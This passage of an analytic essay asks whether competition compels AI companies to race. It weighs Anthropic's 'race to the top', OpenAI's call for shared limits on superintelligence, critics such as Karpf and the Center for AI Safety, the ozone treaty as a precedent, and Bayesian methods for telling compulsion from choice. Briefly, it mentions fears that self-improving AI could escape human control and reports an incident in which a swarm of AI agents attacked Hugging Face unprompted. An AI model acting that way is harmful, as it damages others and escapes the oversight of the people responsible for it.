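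Adoption figures give this view some support. Rajan reports a Census Bureau survey from May 2026 in which 37% of American firms with at least 250 employees used AI in any business function, compared with only 20% of firms with fewer than 20 employees. But Rajan expects competition to eventually force large companies to use AI more fully. Slow adoption also need not reflect a political choice, since a bank may be slow because its records are disorganized. The delay does give voters and regulators time to decide how firms may use AI.

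The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the slow spread and the speed limits. Narayanan has since made the claim more conditional. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but does not think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The keynote also acknowledges that AI is advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research. AI companies do this work themselves, with few outside institutions to slow adoption.

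Slow adoption offers less protection against misuse, since a criminal can use a new model without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted this in their newsletter in May 2026 and argued for resilience, meaning defences spread across society. They regard restrictions on what companies may release as extraordinary measures, because these tend to target harms that have not happened yet and burden companies rather than the people who would commit the harms. Governments also often impose such measures without the usual democratic process. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore put their faith in patient work by ordinary agencies and legislatures. Their 2025 analysis excludes military AI, so it covers little of the rivalry between states.

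### Technological problems and economic ones

The security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes flaws in the technology from problems of incentives in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an essay from August 2026. He counts a model mixing up facts as a technological problem, and whether AI takes revenue from publishers or who pays for its electricity as matters of incentives. Schneier imagines an AI assistant for doctors. The same software could give each doctor more time with patients, or the managers of a practice could use it to give one doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four. If market incentives decide between these outcomes, as Schneier says, whoever pays for health care could change the result, perhaps by paying more for longer appointments.

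Schneier also argues that nothing about the technology requires companies to keep training new models at the largest possible scale. Chinese developers build smaller, cheaper ones and give them away. American law helped push them in this direction, because export controls restricted their access to the best chips. In Switzerland, public institutions built a model called Apertus using licensed data, existing public computers and hydropower, which shows that an organisation can build a model without seeking a profit. To change how most people use AI, though, Apertus would have to win users from companies that spend far more.

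Schneier wants companies to pay the environmental costs of AI and to have a legal duty to serve more than their majority shareholders. He also wants stronger antitrust enforcement. But he dismisses pledges to scale back deployment as futile, given China's success with open models. That is itself a structural argument, because it assumes that others will supply whatever one country gives up. His position is coherent if competition roughly fixes how much AI the world uses but leaves more choice about what people use it for. The essay does not explain why competition would constrain the amount of use more than the purposes.

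### Who writes the rules

A structuralist can accept that laws matter and still ask why lawmakers write the laws they do. Lindblom argued that legislators need private investment, and they also fear falling behind other countries. If they face the same pressures as executives, then showing that laws shape the use of technology doesn't show that lawmakers are free to choose how it is used. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this when they consider a government that cannot raise capital taxes because the owners of capital are influential or might move it abroad.

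Recent history partly supports the structuralist. Congress kept making machines cheaper relative to workers, and when the most generous tax allowance began to lapse, it made the allowance permanent. Kapoor and Narayanan, whose remedy depends on ordinary policymaking, complain of "sclerosis in the federal government". In Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), Alberto Garzón defends Acemoglu against criticism from the free-market magazine The Economist, but still finds his proposals too vague. Anyone proposing equal taxes on machines and workers needs to explain who would get them through Congress.

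Still, moving the problem to the legislature changes it, because a legislature can do things that a company cannot. Congress, for example, can change the tax rates that the firm in the table has to accept. *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All* (Santens, 2026) describes a paper by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas that makes a related point about layoffs. Firms may be unable to stop an automation race on their own, even when they know it will hurt them, but a tax on all of them could slow it. Legislators also answer to voters, and some employers will support a rule that binds their competitors too, as the Staffordshire potters did. None of this guarantees a good law, but it does mean that one cannot infer what lawmakers must do from what firms must do.

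### The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

The history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) shows that a rule can hold in a competitive industry. Companies sold these chemicals for refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. A producer that stopped on its own would have lost customers to its competitors. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted broad limits for years and stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980. The substitutes would cost more, and few customers would buy them while CFCs were still available.

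In 1986 the American CFC producers publicly supported international limits. They had reason to expect new rules at home, and a treaty would bind their foreign competitors too. DuPont resumed its research. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments required them to stop almost completely by 1996, and developing countries to do the same by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and world production of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty controls has fallen by about 99%.

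The treaty held partly because it reduced what each competitor could gain by staying out or cheating. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a government could not easily win export business by refusing to sign. Rich countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones convert their factories. Scientists could also check for cheating by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal production.

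DuPont had largely given up on substitutes for CFCs when it saw no market for them, and limits on CFCs created that market. Chemical companies did profit from the phase-out, and a structuralist may say that this is why it worked, but government limits had made the substitutes profitable. *Power and Progress* says that governments can change which inventions are profitable in much this way. However, much less money was at stake than in AI, and no state thought that CFCs would give it power over another.

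AI has only some of the features that helped the ozone treaty. A few companies make the most capable models, as a few made most CFCs. Air sampling can detect CFCs, but it can't show what a company is running on its servers. Kapoor and Narayanan add that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and that hostile states can match the best models within months. A similar rule is therefore most likely to work where inspectors can see how AI is used and companies can sell something nearly as good instead. An employer that screens job applicants with AI could probably accept such a rule, but a government that expects AI to help it win a war would have much more reason to cheat.

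## The AI companies' own case for competing

Governments can change which conduct competition rewards. Anthropic claims that a company can too, by succeeding in the market while taking more care than its rivals, so that the rivals lose something if they don't follow. It calls this the "race to the top", and the idea helps explain why people who think AI could cause a catastrophe are building it. OpenAI's leaders defend their part in the competition on somewhat different grounds.

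### Why a careful company would take part

The companies argue that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so a company that abstains prevents very little and gives up its influence over how others build it. OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, says that the company must be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, says that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic's "middle way" is to build it carefully and still succeed commercially.

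In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei also argues that the chance of an AI disaster isn't fixed and depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He adds that well-built AI may be among the best defences against AI that other people build carelessly or misuse.

An example with invented numbers shows what must be true for the argument to hold. Suppose five companies are equally likely to build the first extremely powerful AI. One is careful, and its AI would cause a disaster with probability 5%. The probability is 15% for each of the others. If the careful company stays out, the overall risk is 15%. If it takes part and its rivals carry on as before, the risk is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 15%, or 13%.

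| What the careful company does | Risk from each rival's AI | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 15% | 15% |
| Takes part, and rivals don't change | 15% | 13% |
| Takes part, and rivals copy its precautions | 12% | 10.6% |
| Takes part, and rivals hurry to keep up | 18% | 15.4% |

The company's own good conduct makes only a small difference, because a rival will probably finish first. The company's effect on its rivals matters more. If its presence pushed their risk above 17.5%, staying out would have been better, however careful the company was.

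### How the race to the top is supposed to work

Amodei describes several ways one company's good practices could spread. Anthropic can publish a safety method, which its competitors can then use. It can publish detailed analyses of its models' risks to help the public and officials oversee the industry. It can also attract people who want to work for a responsible company, which gives other employers a reason to match it.

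Amodei's most specific evidence concerns recruits. He says many candidates have joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

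The race to the top can work even if rivals become no more conscientious. A company that cares only about profit may adopt a responsible practice if it would otherwise lose good engineers. The race is therefore itself a structural mechanism, and it should work on much the same executives that Marx or the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong had in mind.

But it should work only when a rival would lose more by refusing a practice, in recruits and customers, than by adopting it. A company might let in outside inspectors to avoid losing ten good researchers, but it probably wouldn't give up a six-month lead to keep them. Amodei's proposals fit this pattern. In September, he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. He did not think Anthropic could limit the rate of AI progress by itself, since that requires coordination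 among companies, help from governments and, eventually, some agreement with China.

The story about recruits also comes from Amodei himself, and what candidates say may not reliably show what people want. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that applicants may praise a practice of Anthropic's to seem a good fit for the company. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. The practice would still spread, but the effect might not last once rivals noticed their mistake.

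### Leading and speeding up

Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has handled this imperfectly, though he thinks its record supports the strategy. He also says it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic encourages its rivals to run two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. The first doesn't make up for the second if even the best current practices are badly inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes. Amodei himself says that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, so Anthropic could perhaps keep much of its influence in second place. It is less clear whether it could keep its investors, since so much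 of its value depends on expected growth.

The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as evidence that Anthropic's use of AI to build better AI (recursive self-improvement) has nearly doubled the speed of development. If other companies would have reached the same speed a few months later, Anthropic is responsible only for the speed-up during those months. Amodei says recursive self-improvement has begun across the industry, which is some reason to think other companies would have caught up.

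### Why Amodei does not want to stop

In one interview, Amodei, a safety-minded chief executive, called a pause "just not possible". He said that geopolitical adversaries would keep building AI, and that anyone proposing even slight restraint would face opposition from financial interests, which he described as "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me". He was using both of the main structural arguments, about capital and about rival states, to explain what his company could not do.

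In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that it has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The last two reasons don't involve compulsion. Someone who held them would want to build AI even without competition, and investors would gladly fund them. It is hard to tell from outside how much competition influences him. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei said in December he would support a pause if it were global, verifiable and included China. That suggests the rivalry between states matters a great deal to him.

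Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disputes the word "infeasible". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. This plan would test whether the race can be slowed by offering China a deal, whereas Amodei mostly treats the race as fixed. Lifland also thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If so, careful American companies could not make the risk very small without an international agreement, even if they all copied Anthropic.

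In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard argues that Amodei doesn't show how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, when factories, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant.

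### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, argues that commercial competition drives progress, gives people a choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. It also says that, for their security, countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Altman and Brockman want people to keep their freedom and their control over the future, and they give this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people.

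Anthropic's Dario Amodei sees ordinary competition as a danger that good companies must counteract, whereas OpenAI also values it as a safeguard. OpenAI says in *built for broad benefit* that the safer future is one where power is "broadly distributed". On this reasoning, a company can do some good by competing even if it is no more careful than its rivals, because its absence would leave power in fewer hands. But more competitors can also make the race more dangerous, as in the model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues.

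Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond our control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding". They therefore want companies to agree on limits that can loosen as safety methods improve, and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

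*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh for an opening proposal, but the omissions matter because, in a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement that nobody checks or enforces leaves each side with the same reason to race as before. According to Outlook Business' *openai scientist warns ai could outpace human control calls for slowdowns*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already accepted in September that AI laboratories could not deal with the risks alone and asked for closer cooperation with governments.

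### How much the companies concede

Someone who believes in structural compulsion could agree with most of this. Both companies assume that the industry will build powerful AI whatever any one company does. Amodei says that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and OpenAI's leaders say that caution puts a company at a disadvantage unless its rivals are cautious too. Both companies ask for outside help with slowing down, the hardest form of restraint for them.

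The AI companies argue that a developer in the race can still do something about it. They think it has enough slack to adopt some good practices, and Amodei adds that these practices can spread. This is compatible with the weaker reading of compulsion, in which an actor can deviate but loses something by doing so. Evidence of strong competitive pressure is therefore not enough to refute them. It would have to show that the pressure leaves them no slack, or that their example has no effect on anyone else.

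### Who should set the pace

The media scholar Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom and believes Amodei is sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf doesn't consider any of this inevitable. He thinks regulation can change what the market rewards, but that letting the companies design it is a mistake.

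Karpf's main example is the evaluators inside Anthropic. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earned, he argues, they would eventually apply for jobs there. If the company's own backers paid them as well as the staff, they would hardly be independent. Karpf expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop Enron's fraud.

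Part of this criticism does not apply to Amodei, who asked governments in September to require evaluators at other companies and in November proposed a law to do so. A law would provide the enforcement Karpf wants, though it would still have to specify who pays. Karpf also complains that Amodei supports only rules that give Anthropic an advantage. Compulsory audits probably cost less for a company that already has them. But Amodei's November proposals would also let American states pass stricter laws and would leave companies open to lawsuits even if they had complied with the federal law. Those provisions are harder to explain as self-interest.

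It is also hard to judge a company's motives when it benefits from a rule it proposes. Karpf finds this suspicious. But the race to the top is meant to make careful conduct profitable, so if the theory is right, Anthropic should sometimes profit from good rules. Its response to a good rule that hurt it more than its rivals would be a better sign of its motives.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a broad coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and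 Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

The signatories include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. They can hardly all think that Anthropic should slow down. They seem to agree mainly that it has too much power and an undeserved reputation. In *'Not a safe AI company'*, Constantin (2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". His warning is an objection to the reasoning behind the race to the top, because a company that believes its lead makes everyone safer can justify almost anything that extends it.

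Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, instead accuses Anthropic's executives of hypocrisy, saying they warn of extinction in public while boasting to investors about self-improving AI in private. The institute cites a leaked investor presentation from 2023, but some of its best evidence comes from Anthropic's public share prospectus. There the company disclosed that Claude, its AI model, wrote over 90% of its own code. It also warned that it might soon reach its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. Anthropic has a conflict of aims, but it publishes both its warnings and its sales pitch.

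Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improving AI immediately and to press for a law that makes its competitors stop too. Amodei partly agrees in his November essay. He calls it dangerous for any company to let AI build its successors without human involvement, and suggests a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model may help improve later ones. He does not offer to stop first. Aguirre doesn't seem to expect Anthropic's example to be enough either, since he also wants a binding law.

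### A story every racer can tell

In the table above, one company really was more careful than the rest. Suppose instead that all five companies carry a 15% risk, but each believes that its own risk is 5% and everyone else's is 15%. Each calculates that by taking part it lowers the overall risk from 15% to 13%, so all five join the race believing that they are making it safer. The risk is still 15%, or more if they push each other to move faster.

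This reasoning can also produce new competitors. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic. A Chinese developer could argue that it must not leave superintelligence to the Americans, much as Amodei argues about authoritarian states. In its Charter, OpenAI tried to limit the problem by promising to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI first. But OpenAI would decide which projects were safety-conscious, and a company founded on doubts about its rivals may never decide that one of them qualifies.

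Some developers probably are more careful than others, so the claim to be a good influence may be true of some companies. But because every company can make that claim, a company's belief in its own good influence is very weak evidence, even when the belief is sincere, and outsiders need to look at what its rivals do.

### What would count as success

The race to the top succeeds when a rival adopts a safety practice that it would not otherwise have adopted. In June 2026 Amodei was encouraged that other companies had come round to positions Anthropic had held for years, and Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. But agreement is not enough, because a chief executive can easily praise a proposal without adopting it.

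Even when a rival really adopts a practice, Anthropic's influence may not be the cause. If OpenAI brings in evaluators with employee-like access, it might be copying Anthropic, following the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommended similar steps across the industry, or reacting to an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. The evidence for Anthropic's influence would be stronger if a rival had refused a practice, then changed its mind after losing recruits or customers over it, with no new law or accident in between. It would be stronger still if companies that don't compete with Anthropic for the same people had not changed their practices.

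Any such gain would also have to outweigh the added risk from moving faster. If OpenAI let evaluators in because Anthropic had done so, but cut its safety testing from eight weeks to four to keep up with Anthropic's next model, the launch might be more dangerous despite the evaluators.

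## How to tell compulsion from choice

A company's change of policy or pursuit of profit can have several causes. Suppose a company promises never to sell AI for monitoring employees, and two years later it does. The sale alone doesn't show whether competition forced the company to sell, its leaders could have refused but preferred the money, or they never meant the promise.

The strength of the sale as evidence depends on which of these explanations we are comparing. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, advise researchers to test a theory against specific rivals and not just against the possibility that it is false. They imagine a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. If the only other suspect is a stranger, the glove is strong evidence against its owner. It is much weaker evidence if the other suspect is the owner's bitter ex-spouse, who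 could have planted it. Similarly, a broken promise is good evidence of compulsion if the alternative is that the leader was sincere and free to keep it, but almost no evidence if the alternative is that the leader never meant it.

### Where the predictions differ

The table compares what each explanation predicts.

| What happens | Competition compels companies | Leaders are sincere and have room to act | Leaders never meant their promises |
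|---|---|---|---|
| Companies face equal pressure | They act alike | They differ, in line with their leaders' beliefs | Their promises don't predict their conduct |
| A promise becomes costly | They break it | They often keep it | They break it even if they can easily afford it |
| The leader or legal form changes | Conduct stays the same | Conduct may change | Conduct changes if the new leader is sincere |
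| One company refuses a use of AI | A rival soon supplies it | It may come late or never, if others refuse too | Companies refuse only what wouldn't pay |
| A rule binds all rivals | Conduct changes, and companies may have asked for the rule | Conduct changes less, because some already behaved that way | Conduct changes only as far as someone enforces the rule |

To compare companies under equal pressure, a researcher needs a measure of pressure that doesn't depend on how the companies behave. Otherwise, a believer in compulsion could say that any cautious company must have been under less pressure. The measure could include how many months of cash a company has, how close its nearest rival is and whether investors can remove its chief executive. Even if companies under equal pressure act alike, that may be only because their leaders think alike.

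Boards often replace chief executives because the company is in trouble, and the trouble may itself change what the company does, so a change of leader is not a clean natural experiment. Economists have the same difficulty with countries. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* notes that coups are less likely when growth is good, and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election during a recession. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore studied leaders who died in office, since the timing of such deaths is unlikely to depend on the economy. According to Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*, they collected data on 1,108 leaders from 130 countries, of whom 65 died in office of natural causes and 12 in accidents.

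Jones and Olken compared economic growth before and after national leaders died in office from accidents or natural causes. They found that leaders affect growth, most strongly in autocracies, where they face fewer constraints. The successors had reached power through the same political systems, so the finding is also evidence against the idea that a system lets only one kind of leader rise. National growth is very different from AI policy, but the same method can be applied to companies. A chief executive's resignation because of illness is a better test than a dismissal after a bad year. A new legal form is a poor test if the company chose it, because cautious companies may be more likely to choose protective forms. A change imposed by a court ruling or a new law would be a better test.

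A company that refuses a use of AI shows that it was able to refuse, but its refusal may not change the outcome. To judge whether the outcome changed, a researcher has to decide how much delay and loss of quality still count as the same outcome. Suppose a rival supplies a similar surveillance tool 18 months later, with twice as many errors. The buyer got its tool, but the refusal delayed it and may have made it less useful. A researcher who sets the limits only after seeing the result can make the refusal look either futile or effective.

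### What a common rule can reveal

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling gives an example of people who wanted a rule to bind them. He quotes a Newsweek report on ice hockey players, written after a stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. Many players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One called it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. He said everyone would wear one if the league required it. Another player, Don Awrey, vowed to wear one whatever anybody said, but Schelling remarks that television viewers in Boston knew he didn't.

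The hockey star Bobby Hull said he went without a helmet out of vanity, and a rule requiring helmets would make vain players wear them too. So even if the rule works, that doesn't show that competition was what held players back. Who supports the rule beforehand is better evidence. A player who fears only the disadvantage of wearing a helmet should vote for the rule, while a vain player should vote against it. Companies can be judged similarly by how they lobby, especially in private, though a large company may also support a rule because it hurts smaller ones.

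The effects of binding rules also help test some of the wider views of AI. If a rule permanently changes conduct, that fits both the view that competition compels companies and the view that law decides what competition rewards. It counts against the view that the technological future is already determined, since on that view a rule can only delay what will happen anyway.

A rule may not need to bind everyone. For a prisoner's dilemma with many players, Schelling defines k as the smallest number who can cooperate and be better off than if nobody had, even though the rest take advantage of them. Suppose five AI companies are racing and k is 3. Three of them could gain from a binding agreement to slow down, even if the other two kept racing. If those three never try to reach one, competition from the other two is a poor excuse for racing. If k is 5, a single holdout would make the agreement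 worse for its members than the race.

### Choosing the test cases

The most useful promises for telling compulsion from choice are those that would hurt a company to keep but that it could probably survive keeping. If a company with no military customers promises not to build weapons, all three explanations predict that it will keep its word until someone offers it a contract, so the promise doesn't help us choose between them before then. If keeping a promise would bankrupt the company within a month, even a sincere leader might break it. The loss therefore has to be compared with what the company can afford to lose. Giving up $10 million in sales means little to a company that earns billions.

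The promise also has to be specific and dated. "We will test our models thoroughly" leaves the company to decide what counts as thorough. An outsider could check a promise such as "From 1 March, outside testers will have eight weeks with each new model before release." *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) shows how much this matters. It scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, using what they had publicly disclosed. The average was 53%, and the highest score was OpenAI's 83.3%. Eleven companies scored zero on the commitment to protect model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a stolen model. Some of them may have had good security and disclosed nothing about it, so a zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise.

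Researchers should choose their cases before they know how each one ended. Suppose companies make 20 costly promises, keep 12 and break 8. Journalists report all 8 broken promises but only 2 of the others, because a kept promise is rarely news. Someone who works from press reports will conclude that companies break 80% of their costly promises, when the true figure is 40%. It is safer to list every promise in force on a certain date and follow all of them. Levy, in *Case Studies*, distinguishes case studies that generate hypotheses from those that test them. If a scandal persuaded someone of structural compulsion, it has already generated the hypothesis, so the same facts can't be a fresh test of it.

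With only a few companies to study, a researcher's choice of which to study also matters. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, recommends cases in which a theory is especially likely or unlikely to hold. Robert Michels, who believed that a small elite ends up running every organisation, studied a grassroots organisation with strong democratic ideals. If an elite ran even that one, elites probably ran most others. In another of Flyvbjerg's examples, a clinic investigating whether organic solvents caused brain damage studied a workplace that followed all the safety rules, because damage there would make damage likely in less careful workplaces.

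The most likely case for structural compulsion is a company with close rivals, little cash and impatient investors. If it keeps a costly promise and survives, that is reason to doubt the theory in other cases too. The least likely case that still tests the theory is a company under ordinary pressure whose leaders have strong convictions and legal protection against dismissal. If they fight to keep a promise and competition still defeats them, less determined leaders would probably have given way sooner. A rich company with no close rival doesn't provide this test, because breaking a promise it could easily afford to keep is evidence of indifference or insincerity.

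Researchers can misjudge whether a case is a good test. Flyvbjerg chose to study the Danish city of Aalborg because rational planning seemed stronger there than anywhere else. He reasoned that if planners gave way to powerful interests in Aalborg, they would probably do so everywhere in Denmark. Halfway through the study, he realised that the local Chamber of Industry and Commerce was also much stronger than those elsewhere. A researcher could make the same mistake by choosing an AI company because its leaders are unusually committed to safety, if the company also depends unusually heavily on outside investors.

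### Evidence from inside a decision

Process tracing means reconstructing the steps that led to an outcome and comparing them with the steps each explanation predicts. Suppose a company promises eight weeks of safety testing, then cuts it to four. If competition forced the cut, there should be signs that managers learned of a rival's launch before making it, argued about what to do and looked for ways to keep the eight weeks. If they preferred an earlier release, they may have planned the cut before they heard about the rival. If they never meant to keep the promise, the company may never have hired enough people for eight weeks of testing. One decision can therefore provide several pieces of evidence.

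An AI executive may blame competition for a decision whether or not competition forced it. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the fact that someone made a statement as the evidence, and then asking how likely they would be to make it under each explanation. In their example, a president's adviser says that Congress passed a pension reform because the president had appealed to the public. The adviser might well say the same if the president's chief of staff had in fact bribed members of Congress. A private memo from before the decision, in which the AI executive asks the board for money to keep the promise, would be much harder to explain as an excuse.

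### An example with invented probabilities

Suppose a company breaks a costly promise with probability 0.9 if competition compels it, and with probability 0.6 if its leaders have a choice. It then keeps the promise with probability 0.1 under compulsion and 0.4 under choice. These numbers are invented only to show how the evidence accumulates.

By Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds for compulsion by the probability of the evidence under compulsion divided by its probability under choice. A broken promise has a probability of 0.9 under compulsion and 0.6 under choice, so it multiplies the odds by 1.5. Three broken promises multiply them by 1.5³, or about 3.4. A kept promise is stronger evidence because it is rare under compulsion. Its probability is 0.1, compared with 0.4 under choice, so it divides the odds by 4. If the odds start even, three broken promises and one kept promise leave compulsion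 slightly less likely than choice.

This calculation assumes that the episodes are independent once we know whether compulsion or choice is at work, but they seldom are. If three companies drop the same promise in the week after a rival's launch, that is closer to one episode than three. Promises by the same company are also connected, because the same people make them.

Suppose "choice" covers two equally common kinds of leader. Sincere leaders break a costly promise with probability 0.3, and insincere ones with probability 0.9. The average is still 0.6, but a leader who has broken one promise is more likely to be insincere, and so more likely to break the next. The probability of three broken promises under choice is (0.3³ + 0.9³)/2, or 0.378, whereas the simple method gives 0.6³, or 0.216. Under compulsion it is 0.9³, or 0.729, so the odds of compulsion rise to only 0.729/0.378, or about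 1.9.

| Evidence | Odds for compulsion, independent episodes | Odds for compulsion, same leader throughout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One broken promise | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Three broken promises | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Three broken and one kept | 0.84 | 1.6 |

In the last row, the kept promise outweighs the three broken ones if the episodes are independent, but not if the same leader is involved throughout, because an insincere leader is no more likely to keep a promise than a compelled one.

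Fairfield and Charman suggest treating evidence as decisive when it favours one explanation by about 1,000 to 1. If the episodes are independent, about 17 broken promises in a row would be enough. But if the company has the same leader throughout, the odds can never exceed 2 to 1, however many promises it breaks, because compelled and insincere leaders break promises equally often. Only other kinds of evidence, such as internal documents or lobbying, could distinguish compelled leaders from insincere ones.

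Fairfield and Charman warn that such numbers are partly arbitrary, but the numbers can show where people disagree. For someone who thinks leaders with a choice would break a costly promise with probability 0.8, three broken promises multiply the odds of compulsion by only 1.4, even if the episodes are independent. Someone who prefers 0.6 can accept the same facts about a company and still disagree about what they show.

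### Theories that nothing could refute

Evidence can't test a theory that fits every possible result. The philosopher Karl Popper noticed this problem in 1919. *Popper's Account of Scientific Theories* (Popper, 1962) compares a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it with a man who dies trying to save the child. The psychologist Alfred Adler's theory could explain both acts by saying that the men felt inferior, and that one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper concluded that a good theory "forbids certain things to happen", and that a successful prediction supports a theory only if it could have failed.

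The theory of structural compulsion can go wrong when its defenders make it fit any outcome. If a company sells a dangerous product, they say it did so for profit. If the company withholds the product, they say that caution is good marketing or will pay off in the long run. Elster (1979), in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, found this habit in Marxist writing about the state and summed it up as "heads I win, tails you lose". When a government acted against capitalists' short-term interests, Marxists said that it was protecting their long-term interests.

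Marx had done something similar, according to the London Review of Books' *One Hundred Years of Marxist Social Science*. He first held that the state in capitalist societies was a direct tool of the capitalist class. After the French and German middle classes stepped back from power following the revolutions of 1848, he argued that a partly independent state served them better, because workers would have to divide their energy between two enemies.

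Elster's more specific objection, which applies to the selection argument, is that only someone who plans ahead can accept a loss now for a larger gain later. If the market merely rewards whoever is growing now, a company that gives up profit this year falls behind its competitors before any later benefit arrives. So anyone who explains restraint by long-run profit must assume that leaders planned it and that the company could survive the wait. A company that can give up profit for several years has slack, and its leaders have some choice about how to use it.

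Restraint is sometimes profitable, and a believer in compulsion can explain it that way as long as the explanation could be proved wrong. Suppose a company turns down surveillance contracts, supposedly to attract hospitals as customers. The believer should say in advance how many hospitals would have to sign up, and by when, to make this worthwhile. If few sign up and the company still refuses the contracts three years later, that explanation has failed.

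People who trust a company's good intentions should also say in advance what would count against their view. Otherwise they can defend whatever it does, saying that it releases a powerful model to gain influence over the industry, delays one out of caution and drops a promise because it has learned more. They should name a profitable use the company will refuse, how much revenue it will give up and what would count as breaking its word. They also need a rule for revised promises, since companies can rewrite a policy before they violate it. A fair rule would count a promise as broken if the company loosens it just as it becomes expensive to keep, unless the company had already published the conditions for loosening it and those conditions have been met.

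## How much room competition leaves to firms

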